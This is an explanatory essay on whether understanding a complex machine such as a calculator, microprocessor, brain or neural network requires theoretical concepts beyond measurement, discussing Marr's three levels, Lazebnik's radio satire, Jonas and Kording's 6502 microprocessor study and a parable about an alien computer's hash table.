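# Whether Understanding a Complex Machine Requires the Right Theoretical Concepts

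## What it means to understand a machine

People who study complex systems, such as brains and computer chips, disagree about whether measurement alone is enough to understand them. Measurement here means any record of a system's parts, wiring or activity, or of how the system responds when someone alters it. Some researchers expect a complete enough record to lead eventually to an explanation. Others hold that an investigator also needs the right theoretical concept, meaning an abstract idea of what the parts do together, such as computation or feedback, which no instrument records.

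A pocket calculator makes the disagreement concrete. Suppose an investigator can read the voltage on every wire inside one, at every instant, and can force any wire high or low to see what follows. She is patient, good at statistics, and knows her physics, but she has never met the idea of addition. She presses 3, plus, 4, equals, and watches thousands of voltages change and a few bars light up on the display. Could she get from there to arithmetic? (Two researchers tried something close to this on a real chip, the 6502 microprocessor, using the ordinary methods of neuroscience.)

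### Five achievements

Whether understanding a machine requires the right theoretical concepts depends on what someone needs to do with it. People use "understanding" for at least five things: predicting what a machine will do, controlling it, repairing it, rebuilding it and explaining it. A person can easily be able to do some of these but not others.

Prediction may be the easiest task for her. The voltages at one instant, together with the physics of transistors, largely determine the voltages at the next, so she could write a simulation that showed the right digits for sums she had never tried. It would be slow and enormous, and it would not contain the word "sum". She can learn to control the calculator by forcing the voltage on different wires and noting which ones change the last digit on the display. Researchers call such a trial an intervention. To repair a broken calculator, she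 needs a working one to compare it with, so that she can replace whichever part behaves differently. This method fails if the fault is in the design, because every copy makes the same mistake and she cannot tell that it is a mistake.

Rebuilding the calculator also takes little understanding if she copies it part for part. Making one out of brass wheels would take more, since she would have to know what to preserve while changing every component. Explaining how it works is harder still. Suppose she wants to know why a certain wire goes high when she adds 7 and 5 but stays low when she adds 7 and 2. She can trace the wire back to a transistor, and that transistor back to others, but she cannot say that 7 and 5 make more than nine, so a one has to go into the next column.

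Published lists of criteria overlap with these five. *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science* (2020) reports four that researchers on machine understanding have proposed because they can be measured: predicting a phenomenon, achieving one's objectives with it, explaining it, and re-creating it. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the common themes among neuroscientists are prediction, control and simplicity, but suggests that the best measure may be a better ability to fix existing systems or train new ones. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) uses control as the test, holding that anyone who claims to have reverse-engineered a circuit should be able to edit it.

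Philosophers tend to look for something that underlies these abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of engines they have never seen and anticipate whether and how a change in one part will affect the others. It also separates understanding from the feeling of understanding, which the philosopher Henk de Regt considers neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. For instance, people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift but are badly mistaken. The investigator's own sense of insight would therefore be weak evidence that she understood the machine, and somebody would have to check what she could do.

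### One device, two descriptions

The smallest piece of a calculator that does arithmetic is a two-input binary adder, which engineers call a half adder. Binary notation writes numbers with the digits 0 and 1, so two is written as 10. The half adder takes two binary digits and outputs two. An AND gate, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, produces the carry. An XOR gate, whose output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, produces the sum digit.

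| A | B | Carry (A AND B) | Sum (A XOR B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The carry is in the twos column, so the two outputs together give the total: A + B = 2 × carry + sum. In the last row, 1 + 1 = 2 × 1 + 0.

The same device can also be described in volts. Two wires go in and two come out, and each normally sits near 0 volts or near 5. With both inputs near 0, both outputs stay near 0. If one input rises to about 5 volts, the second output rises too, a few nanoseconds later. If the other input rises as well, the second output falls back and the first one rises.

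That description is correct, and with enough detail about the transistors it would also cover the heat the device gives off, how it behaves if an input drifts to 2.5 volts, and why it fails when it gets too hot. The truth table covers none of that, and it would be equally true of a half adder made of cogs. But the description in volts omits three facts without which nothing in the device is a sum: 4.8 and 5.1 volts count as the same thing, a high voltage stands for 1, and the first output is worth twice the second.

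Here, a computation is a process whose physical states stand for values and whose changes follow a rule over those values. Implementation is the relation between a physical system and the computation it carries out. An early account of implementation, by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, required only a mapping that pairs each physical state with a computational state so that the physical changes mirror the computational ones.

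That is too generous, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* shows. A rock warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 stand for 0 and the other two stand for 1, the rock has gone through the sequence 0101, just like a NOT gate that feeds its output back to its input. Most later accounts therefore add a condition about cause, or about what would have happened otherwise. The half adder meets such a condition because each of its four input states leads to the right outputs at any hour, whereas a rock at temperature T in the evening may well not warm to T+1.

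Even with that condition, it is unclear what determines which computation a system performs. The AND gate becomes an OR gate if low voltages stand for 1 and high voltages for 0. A true claim that a system implements a computation may also explain little about the system. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) links good explanation to also having a compact description that helps people predict what the system will do in circumstances they have not observed.

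### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked on vision at MIT, gave the best-known account of what a description of a machine in volts lacks. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision*, Marr (1982) argued that one has to understand any information-processing machine at three levels, using a supermarket cash register as his example.

The top level, which Marr called computational theory, concerns what the machine does and why. The register adds, rather than multiplies, because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order of the goods should not matter, nor should sorting them into two piles and paying for each separately, and returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. These rules do not strictly define addition, although Marr called it a theorem that they do, because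 arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, also obeys all four. But they narrow the choice a great deal without referring to anything inside the register.

At the middle level come the representation and the algorithm, that is, how the machine writes numbers and by what steps it combines them. Thirty-seven can be 37, 100101 or XXXVII, and the choice has consequences, because multiplying in Roman numerals is miserable. The bottom level is the hardware. A child adding on paper, right to left and carrying, may follow the same algorithm as the register while sharing no parts with it. Marr thought the levels only loosely connected, so that knowing one leaves much of the others open. (An earlier version, by Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four levels and kept mechanisms apart from the hardware that realises them.)

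Marr insisted on the top level partly for historical reasons. In the 1950s and 1960s, physiologists recording from single neurons had made exciting discoveries, including cells in the frog's retina that respond to small, dark, moving discs and look very much like bug detectors. In the 1970s such discoveries dried up. Marr thought his colleagues were describing how cells behave without explaining it. Their work failed the rebuilding test described above, since finding neurons that respond to the sight of a hand had not enabled anyone to program a computer to detect hands. He made the same complaint about his own theory of the cerebellum because, even if correct, no one could use it to program a mechanical arm.

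In an often-quoted remark, Marr wrote that studying perception by looking only at neurons is like studying the flight of birds by looking only at feathers: "It just cannot be done." The structure of feathers and the shapes of wings make sense only to someone who understands aerodynamics. He likewise thought that someone who recorded single elements inside an ordinary computer would be unlikely to work out what any of them was doing.

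The comparison is persuasive partly because Marr's readers already knew aerodynamics. It leaves open how people developed that theory and whether studying wings closely helped. Marr also assumed that the system processes information, and critics have used the example of the steam-engine governor to argue against this assumption.

### Whether measurement already depends on theory

Marr accepted the physiologists' recordings and asked what use they were. Two philosophers of science had already argued that theory affects observation itself. N. R. Hanson called seeing "theory-laden" in 1958, and Thomas Kuhn took up the idea in 1962. Kuhn drew on an experiment, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009), in which people glimpsed trick playing cards, such as a black four of hearts, and reported ordinary ones. He also argued that a follower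 of Aristotle watching a pendulum would have noted the stone's weight, its height and the time it took to come to rest, whereas Galileo attended to the radius, the angle and the time per swing. If so, an investigator without the concept of addition might measure the wrong things. The standard objection is that people with opposed theories often agree on the readings. Joseph Priestley thought that burning released a substance called phlogiston, and Antoine Lavoisier thought that it used up oxygen, yet they reported the same water levels in the same test on a tube of gas. Kosso (1998), in *Observation*, replies more generally that an observation may rest on some theory without resting on the theory it is meant to test. That seems right for the calculator, since a voltmeter relies on the theory of electricity and not on arithmetic. Kuhn's point about attention still holds in a weaker form, because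 even with a complete record of every wire, the investigator has to choose which of its millions of numbers to look at together.

### Three senses of "requires"

Marr's chapter makes three claims about the top level without distinguishing them. His remark about feathers means that studying the parts alone cannot succeed. Just before it, he says only that people will probably understand an algorithm "more readily" through the problem it solves. He also introduces the three levels as what someone must grasp to understand a device completely. Anyone who says that understanding requires the right concept could mean any of these claims, and different evidence bears on each.

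The strongest claim is that understanding requires the concept in principle, so that no amount of measurement would bring the investigator to understand her calculator unless she got the idea of addition from elsewhere. A person or program that began without the concept and arrived at it from the records would refute this claim, but it is hard to be sure that any investigator really began without it. Somebody who sorts the voltages into highs and lows, and then looks for a rule that turns two inputs into one output, already has a good part of the answer. Failed attempts do little to support the claim, because more measurement might have helped. A defender of the claim has to give a reason why it could not help. The best candidate is underdetermination, in which several incompatible explanations fit all the measurements.

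A more modest claim is that understanding requires the concept in practice. Measurement could eventually lead to the concept, but the search would take too long without a better starting point. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same records, telling only one group about addition, and comparing how long each takes to understand the machine. If the uninformed group is just as fast, the claim is wrong, at least for that machine. Any result would apply only to the searchers and tools tested, and a faster search method could overturn it.

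History offers softer evidence. Quanta Magazine's *Does Computer Science Need Computers?* recounts that Alan Turing worked out his theory of computation before general-purpose computers existed, as a model of a person doing calculations. Yet the central question of complexity theory, why some problems seem to have no fast algorithm, looked worth exploring only once researchers had real computers in the 1960s, though people could have asked it centuries earlier. Similarly, nobody thought of entropy, a measure of disorder, until people were building steam engines. Working with machines does lead people to new concepts, which counts against the claim in principle, but those concepts came late, which supports it in practice.

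The remaining claim is that having the right concept is part of what "understanding" means, so someone who lacks it does not understand the machine, however well they predict its behaviour. No experiment on a calculator could settle that. The limited evidence consists of considered judgements about cases. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, compare Johannes Kepler, who reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary records to three laws, with a stenographer who copies the same records into shorthand. Both shorten the records, but only Kepler advances anyone's understanding of the planets. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) likewise calls prediction necessary but insufficient for deep scientific understanding.

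Philosophers such as Robert Brandom disagree, holding that understanding simply is practical mastery. Queloz and Beckmann themselves define it as having a mental model that enables prediction, and they allow for "opaque understanding", which is high predictive power in a form too complex for people to read. Under that definition, the difference between a good enough simulation of the calculator and an understanding of it starts to look like a matter of degree. Someone who has argued that measurement could never suffice may also be tempted to use the definitional claim to dismiss a case where it did, by replying that the result was not real understanding.

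### Neural networks

The owner of an artificial neural network is closer to the investigator's situation than anyone studying a brain, because the owner can read every number in the network. The network consists of simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the unit's activation on that input, and it goes to units in the next layer.

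A half adder with binary inputs A and B needs only two units between its inputs and outputs. One unit has the activation f(A + B) and the other has f(A + B − 1), where f replaces negative numbers with zero. The second activation is the carry, since it equals 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The sum digit is the first activation minus twice the second.

The weights of a large network come from training, rather than from anyone choosing them by hand. They start random. The network receives an example, and a program measures how far the output is from the desired one, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the network performs the task.

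*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that people understand those lines well enough to teach them. The trained network has millions of weights, all open to inspection, but Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they understood how it told a cat from a dog. A full mathematical description would not have helped. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that a language model could be written out as a single giant function, but that this alone would be useless for explaining what the model does in a given context.

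Lillicrap and Kording suspected that the missing concept might not exist. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games. No one knows a compact set of rules for the board game Go, and a network that plays it well may not have one either. Much of what an object-recognition network has to store is detail about the world, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. Lillicrap and Kording advised neuroscientists to study how brains learn, which seemed more likely to have a short description. But they did not rule out that someone would find an intermediate language in which people could write such networks directly instead of training them.

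## A microprocessor studied with the methods of neuroscience

A neuroscientist whose methods lead to a wrong conclusion about the brain may never find out, because nobody knows the right one. Some researchers have therefore suggested trying the methods of biology on machines that engineers already understand, and checking the conclusions against the design. A cell biologist proposed this in 2002 as a thought experiment about a broken radio, and in 2017 two researchers published a real attempt with a computer chip.

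### The biologist's radio

The cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), he complained that his field seemed to understand less as it learned more. Biologists had published over 23,000 papers on p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, but its function seemed more mysterious than ever. His high school mathematics teacher had recommended testing any approach on a problem with a known solution, so he chose a broken transistor radio with about a hundred parts. He imagined biologists trying to fix it, knowing only that it was a box that should play music.

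In his story, the biologists buy many identical working radios and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles and study the ones that malfunction. A lucky researcher finds a wire whose removal stops the music. The wire leads to a long extendable object, which everyone agrees to call the Most Important Component, until a graduate student finds a graphite object that some radios need instead. Supporters of the two objects fight until somebody discovers a switch that determines which one matters. Anyone who knows radios will recognise the objects as aerials for different wavebands. The biologists have correctly identified which part is necessary and when, but they lack the concept of a radio wave, so they cannot explain why.

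The biologists' catalogue of parts helps with some repairs. If a part is red in every working radio but black and smelling of burnt paint in the broken one, they can replace it. But some parts have to be tuned, and a badly tuned part looks the same and is connected the same way as a well-tuned one. Lazebnik thought the biologists would fix a badly tuned radio only by luck, while a trained repairman could almost certainly fix it.

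He attributed the difference to language. Engineers draw circuits in a standard notation that gives the quantities that matter, such as a capacitor's capacitance, and leaves out details such as its colour. They can recognise an amplifier in the diagram of a device they have never seen and calculate what it will do. He said biologists put a favourite protein in the middle of the page and connect it to everything else with arrows. When colleagues objected that they knew too little about cells to describe them formally, he replied that without a formal description they might not know what to measure. Biochemists, for example, had compared measured reaction rates with calculated ones and looked for a missing enzyme where the two disagreed.

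Lazebnik's remedy has two parts, a notation and the circuit theory behind it. Someone who copied the diagram perfectly without knowing what a capacitor does would gain little from it. The radio stayed broken, which Lazebnik blamed partly on the loss of its diagram. The essay is also a satire, in which he chose to make the biologists fail.

Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, extended the joke to a desktop computer. One researcher measures voltages across the motherboard, another photographs the heat coming off the parts, and a third collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer. By comparing 25 healthy machines with 25 faulty ones, they learn to diagnose a broken disk controller, but they still cannot say how a computer works. Brown suggested that an engineer would understand a radio once he had traced its components and drawn the circuit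 diagram, and the experiment on the chip began with such a diagram.

### A chip with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, a nearly identical version of which ran Atari's home video game console. They wanted to get around a problem that Jonas described in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*. Neuroscientists need the right data to test their algorithms, but they need tested algorithms to tell whether the data are useful.

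A group of enthusiasts, Visual6502, had already dissolved the casings of several chips in hot sulfuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out the wiring from the pictures. Their map of the microprocessor, its connectome, covers 3,510 transistors, each a tiny switch. The photographs did not capture another 1,018 transistors of a different type, which pull wires up to a high voltage, so the group inferred those from the rest of the circuit. Even the wiring map therefore required knowledge of how people build circuits, though not of what this circuit computes.

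A simulator based on the map gives the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. It is accurate enough to run the original games. If being able to predict a machine's behavior is enough to understand it, the microprocessor was already understood before the study began.

Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They simulated ten seconds of each with nobody playing, because the simulator was far too slow and nobody had yet reconstructed the hardware that reads the joystick.

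Jonas and Kording judged the methods of neuroscience by how much they recovered of what an engineering student learns about a processor. The processor reads an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch on other parts of the chip, such as the arithmetic unit, which might add the contents of two registers (small stores holding one byte each). The result goes back to a register or to memory, and the processor reads the next instruction. These parts are organized in a hierarchy. The arithmetic unit contains adders, the adders consist of gates, and the gates consist of transistors.

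The first analysis used an algorithm designed for nervous systems to sort the transistors around three of the registers into types, according to what each one connects to and at what distance. One type contained the transistors that hold a stored value in step with the clock. Two others mostly inverted signals, turning high into low, and another controlled the registers' access to the shared wires that carry data. The chip has only one physical type of transistor, so these types reflect the transistors' places in the circuit. This was one of the better results, because the groups match real differences in what the transistors do. But the algorithm did not name the groups, and the people who recognised one of them as inverters already knew what an inverter was.

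### Breaking one part at a time

Neuroscientists have long studied lesions, which are injuries to a particular part of the brain, to find out what that part is needed for. Jonas and Kording gave the chip 3,510 different lesions. Each time, they forced one transistor permanently on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. For 1,565 transistors it made no difference, and for 1,560 all three games failed. Another 200 lesions stopped two of the games, and 186 stopped just one. (The four published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

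Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that some of the 186 transistors are Donkey Kong transistors because removing them stops that game and nothing else. The transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding, that any program may use, so one that only Donkey Kong needed might well matter for a fourth game. The neuroscientist Charles Gross used to warn students about this mistake, according to *What do neural nets and quantum theory tell us about mind*. In his example, someone pulls a tube out of a radio, hears a whine, and names the tube "the whine center".

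The half adder has an AND gate for the carry and an XOR gate for the sum digit. It is small enough to show where the reasoning goes wrong. The table lists the total the device outputs for each sum, with wrong answers in bold.

| Damage | 0 + 0 | 0 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 1 + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND gate stuck at 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| XOR gate stuck at 0 | 0 | **0** | **0** | 2 |
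| AND gate stuck at 1 | **2** | **3** | **3** | 2 |

Disabling the AND gate makes only 1 + 1 fail, while disabling the XOR gate makes only 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 fail. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation and traditionally take it as evidence that two parts make independent contributions. By that reasoning, the half adder has one centre for 1 + 1 and another for adding 1 to 0.

The investigator can test that conclusion on larger numbers with a longer adder, where the carry from the first column goes on to the second. If the AND gate in the first column is dead, 3 + 1 gives 2, 5 + 3 gives 6, and every other sum of two odd numbers also comes out two too small. The gate looked specific to 1 + 1 because the investigator had tried only four sums. A second investigator, who jams parts on instead of off, would reach the opposite conclusion. Of the original four sums, an AND gate stuck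 at 1 leaves only 1 + 1 correct, so the gate would seem to be needed for every sum except 1 + 1.

Still, an investigator could learn a good deal from that table. She knows which sum she asked for, has tried all the possible inputs, and can see the wrong answers instead of just noting a failure. From the second row she could work out that the gate contributes 2 when both inputs are 1. With the chip, the only result was whether a picture appeared after the processor had run thousands of steps. Jonas and Kording acknowledged that they could have learned more from lesions if they had isolated a single function, perhaps by making the processor repeat the same mathematical operation at every step.

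### Recording without breaking anything

For the remaining analyses, they left the chip intact and studied records of its activity. They treated each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike, the brief electrical pulse that neurons use to signal.

Physiologists often plot how fast a neuron fires against some property of what the animal sees. Jonas and Kording did the same for the processor's transistors while it ran Space Invaders, using the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single clear peak. The published plots show five of these, and the chip's design shows that none of them is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because the game went through stages that differed both in what was on the screen and in what the processor was doing.

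The next test used 64 transistors and the first tenth of a second of the same game. Most pairs of transistors showed hardly any correlation, yet the number switching on together did not match what independent transistors would produce. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak correlations in pairs and strong correlations in groups among real neurons, and have often hoped to learn something from it about how neurons interact. Transistors interact in a very simple way, but nobody could have worked out how from these statistics.

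Jonas and Kording also averaged the switching over regions of the chip, much as a brain scanner averages the activity of many neurons. The averages looked like brain recordings. Each region had its own rhythms, which were by-products of the computation, and the strength of the fluctuations fell as frequency rose, roughly following a power law. Some neuroscientists interpret a power law in brain activity as a sign that the brain keeps itself near a tipping point between order and disorder, but this interpretation makes little sense for a processor. Jonas and Kording admitted that they had expected much sharper peaks, so knowing the chip's design had not let them predict this result.

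"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" also used the same regional averages to infer which parts of the chip influence which. It applied Granger causality, a method that compares two predictions of a signal Y. The first uses only the past of Y, and the second also uses the past of another signal, X. If the second prediction is better, X is said to "Granger-cause" Y, although the calculation shows only that X helps to predict Y. The analysis correctly found that the decoder affects the status bits, which record facts about the latest result, and that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But when the chip ran Donkey Kong, the analysis wrongly indicated that the two parts of the decoder communicate, and when it ran Pitfall, the analysis missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Without the chip's design, an investigator could not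 tell which results were right.

The last analysis used all 3,510 transistors at once. It started from a large table X, with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment, and looked for two smaller tables W and H, containing no negative numbers, whose product is close to X:

X ≈ W × H

H contains a few patterns of activity over time, and W records how much each pattern contributes to each transistor's activity. Jonas and Kording chose six patterns because six gave the most interpretable results, and compared each one with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern followed the chip's clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

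Those findings are true, and a neuroscientist who found something similar in a brain would probably be pleased. But the calculation produced only six curves, and identifying any of them required a list of 25 named signals. The published plots show particularly clear matches from the 150 possible comparisons between curves and signals. Searching a neural network for a chosen concept carries a similar risk of selecting favorable matches. Learning from this analysis that the chip has a clock would also bring no one closer to discovering that it adds numbers.

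### What the critics said

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT, some of the audience said they had had the same idea years earlier, and others said he was attacking a straw man. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* collected opinions from well-known neuroscientists. According to Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, most thoughtful people in the field believed the paper's message but had not said it out loud. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A chip can run any number of programs, but in the brain, he said, "the software is the hardware". He also pointed out that a brain's responses vary, that it has spare circuits that take over when others fail, and that it rewires itself as it learns.

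These are real differences, and Jonas and Kording listed several of them too. They argued that most should make the chip easier to analyse, since it is small, deterministic and built from one type of part. That is a reasonable answer on randomness and complexity, but a weaker one for methods that depend on the brain being organised in a particular way. If neighbouring neurons do similar jobs, for example, averaging over a region of the brain may be more informative than averaging over a region of a chip. Sejnowski's objection concerns what the study shows about brains, though, and the methods still did not explain the chip, which is itself a complex machine.

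The objection that the experiments were poor is more damaging. The games were uncontrolled stimuli, chosen because they ran reliably on the simulator, and the chip did little more than start them up. Jonas and Kording described their own use of the methods as naive. A good physiologist would vary one thing at a time rather than just show an animal a film. neuro4ml, a set of online neuroscience course notes, suggests recording from the transistors only while a player tries to move left, to trace how the chip turns joystick input into movement on the screen. In a public question session archived as *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), Jonas said one critic had concluded that the paper showed only that he was "a bad experimentalist". He added that many colleagues accepted the criticism of every method except the one they used.

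In *Donkey Kong's Legacy*, Bruder (2021), who did fieldwork in neuroscience laboratories, describes the experiment as a clever hoax by researchers who were sure it would fail. Expecting failure would not make the lesion counts or other results false, but the researchers would have had little reason to work hard at making a method succeed.

### Breaking several parts at once

There seems to be no published reanalysis of the 6502 with better methods, but other researchers have taken up the idea of testing methods on known systems. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) recommends it for tinnitus research and notes that people in machine learning already routinely try new methods on standard or artificial data sets.

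*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022), the closest successor to the chip experiment, tested lesions on a small artificial neural network that played Space Invaders. An algorithm that imitates evolution produced the network by adding and removing connections and keeping the versions that scored well. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human, so it had learned something but played poorly.

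They first silenced its units one at a time. Two of the input units mattered a great deal, and a unit labelled 0 hardly mattered. Then they cut the connections one at a time, and the most damaging cut was to a connection from unit 0 to itself. Silencing unit 0 removes that connection and ten others yet does almost no harm, so anyone who had tested only the units would have dismissed unit 0.

To deal with such cases, Fakhar and Hilgetag disabled parts in many combinations and gave each part a Shapley value, a measure from game theory for sharing out credit among the members of a team. Let v(S) be the score when only the parts in the set S are working. Adding part i to the set changes the score by

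v(S with i) − v(S).

The Shapley value of i is the average of this change over all the orders in which one could add the parts, where S contains the parts added before i. There are too many orders to try them all, so they sampled 1,000. By this measure, unit 0 was the most influential unit in the network, and almost all of its influence came from its connection to itself.

This improves on single lesions and answers part of the complaint about naive methods. A half adder can be scored by how many of its four possible sums it gets right, with a disabled gate always giving 0. With both gates disabled, only 0 + 0 comes out right, so the score is 1. With just the AND gate working the score is 2, with just the XOR gate it is 3, and with both it is 4. The AND gate adds 1 and the XOR gate adds 2 whichever comes first, so these are their Shapley values. The credit is fair, since the XOR gate accounts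 for twice as many correct answers. But an investigator could not learn from these values that one of the gates computes the carry.

### Missing concepts or poor experiments?

Some later writers have taken the chip experiment as evidence that data cannot replace theory. Pocket's *How brain scientists forgot that brains have owners* presents it as an illustration of Marr's remark about feathers. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, argues that the study had enough data but lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs. Michael Lewicki, who studies neural processing at Case Western Reserve University, told *Communications of the ACM*, more mildly, that data are necessary but not sufficient. He also doubted that a few researchers' failure shows much about what a whole field could do over decades with specialised tools and theories.

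The experiment was not designed to settle this. Jonas and Kording knew what an adder was but used that knowledge only to interpret their results, and they did not have a second group analyze the same records with it. The failure therefore counts against a particular set of methods applied to three games that no one was playing. It gives no reason to think that measurement could never succeed. They said themselves that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with their current approaches.

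Jonas and Kording thought that better theory would have helped, because someone who knew that the chip contained adders could have looked for them. They wrote that a correct hypothesis about the structure would be fairly easy to test, but that the number of possible models, at least for a brain, is enormous. This supports the claim that, in practice, understanding requires the right concept. However, it is an informed opinion, and they did not measure how long the search would take with or without the concept.

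Better experiments may also depend on having the right concept. To make the chip repeat one addition, someone has to know that it adds and which instruction makes it add. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, written for Stanford's neuroscience institute, Tyler Benster proposed a method that requires less knowledge at the start. Researchers would control the voltages on a single transistor until its behaviour is clear, then do the same with a handful of transistors to find the gates, and then with small circuits such as an adder. The wiring diagram would show how the pieces fit together.

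This looks feasible for the 6502's adder, but not for the whole chip at once. The adder takes two eight-digit binary numbers, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible pairs. The simulator runs a thousand clock cycles per second, so at one sum per cycle it could test them all in about a minute. The whole chip has 3,510 transistors, each on or off, which gives 2³⁵¹⁰ conceivable combinations, a number with more than a thousand digits. The investigator therefore has to divide the chip into pieces first, and in the right places. A piece containing half of the adder and half of a register would give her a table of results with no simple rule behind it. She also has to decide which wires are inputs. She can do all this without the idea of addition, and clusters in the wiring might suggest where to divide the chip. But she already has part of the answer because she is treating the chip as a set of modules,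 much like someone who sorts the calculator's voltages into highs and lows. Benster was less hopeful about the brain, because nobody knows what its modules are or whether it has a hierarchy of them.

If she did get to the end, someone would have to check that she understood the chip and had not merely stored a description of it. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* proposes a strict test, inspired partly by Lazebnik and by Jonas and Kording. The investigator has to write a short program that takes a description of what the system should do instead and outputs the smallest set of changes that would make it do so. If the half adder should output only the last digit of each sum, for example, the program should specify that the AND gate must stay at 0. Because the program has to be short, it cannot simply contain a full simulation of the system. The paper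 also proves that, under certain assumptions, no single program can pass this test for every possible system, even with access to every part. The proof uses Rice's theorem, by which no general method can answer non-trivial questions about what programs compute. This limit applies whether or not the investigator has the right concepts, but it does not rule out success with a particular machine, and the paper works through several small systems for which the test can be passed.

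## An alien computer running an unknown program

Jonas and Kording knew what an adder was before they started on the 6502. In 2024 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI alignment, imagined a machine for which nobody has the right ideas. Explorers in the ruins of an alien civilisation find a working computer. They recognise it as a computer from its wires and rapidly switching memory cells, and they can read its whole memory at every moment. But the program arranges its data in a way no human has thought of. A person could understand the arrangement, but it is not much like anything anyone already knows. The problem is how the explorers should find out what the program does.

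Benson-Tilsen meant this as a parable about minds. He thinks that understanding a mind takes concepts nobody has yet, and that recordings of a brain, or of the numbers inside an AI system, are a poor place to look for them. Nobody can check advice about finding an unknown structure, so he first considers an easier case, using a structure programmers already know, the hash table. An investigator who has never heard of one has to work out what it is from a computer's memory.

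### What a hash table does

Suppose a shop stores the price of everything it sells on a computer. If the program adds each new price to the end of a list, it has to check the entries one by one to find a price, which takes half a million checks on average for a million items. A hash table avoids this search by calculating where each entry belongs. The program applies a fixed rule, the hash function, to the item's number, or key, to get the number of a slot in memory, and stores the price there. To find the price later, it repeats the calculation and goes straight to that slot.

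A computer might store items 4, 9 and 15 in eight slots, numbered 0 to 7. It could choose each item's slot by multiplying its key k by 3 and taking the remainder after dividing by 8, written 3k mod 8. The products are 12, 27 and 45, so the items go in slots 4, 3 and 5. A second computer that uses the rule (5k + 1) mod 8 puts the same items in slots 5, 6 and 4.

| Slot | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
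|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items under 3k mod 8 | | | | 9 | 4 | 15 | | |
| Items under (5k + 1) mod 8 | | | | | 15 | 4 | 9 | |

Lookup works the same way on both computers. When asked for item 9, the first calculates 3 and reads slot 3, while the second calculates 6 and reads slot 6. Someone watching the memory sees different cells change for the same request.

The table's contents also depend on its history. If the shop adds item 12, the first rule gives slot 4, which item 4 already occupies. Programmers call this a collision, and one remedy is to use the next free slot, here slot 6. If item 12 had been added first, it would have taken slot 4 and moved items 4 and 15 along one slot each. When the table gets crowded, the program copies everything into a larger one. With sixteen slots, the original three items move to slots 12, 11 and 13. The computer may also put the table in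 a different region of memory each time the program starts, and some programming languages change the hash function from one run to the next.

A patient observer would still find patterns. The two rows in the table above are mirror images because the two rules are so simple that an item's two slot numbers always add up to 1 or 9. This regularity concerns remainders and has nothing to do with looking up prices. Practical hash functions scramble the keys far more thoroughly than these rules do.

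One reader objected that the puzzle might be impossible, since some hash functions are designed to be hard to reverse. Benson-Tilsen replied that someone who knew what to look for could still recognise the table from its collisions and the moments when it grows. So the records contain enough evidence to identify a hash table, but the investigator can't do so because she lacks the concept.

She also can't choose what goes into the memory. If she could store items 0, 1, 2 and 3 under the first rule, they would land in slots 0, 3, 6 and 1, and she might soon suspect that the program calculates each slot from the item's number. Benson-Tilsen takes away the keyboard and screen, but he calls this restriction artificial and says anyone who can use a computer normally should. His investigator therefore has less control than the owner of a neural network, who can feed it any input.

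### Where new ideas come from

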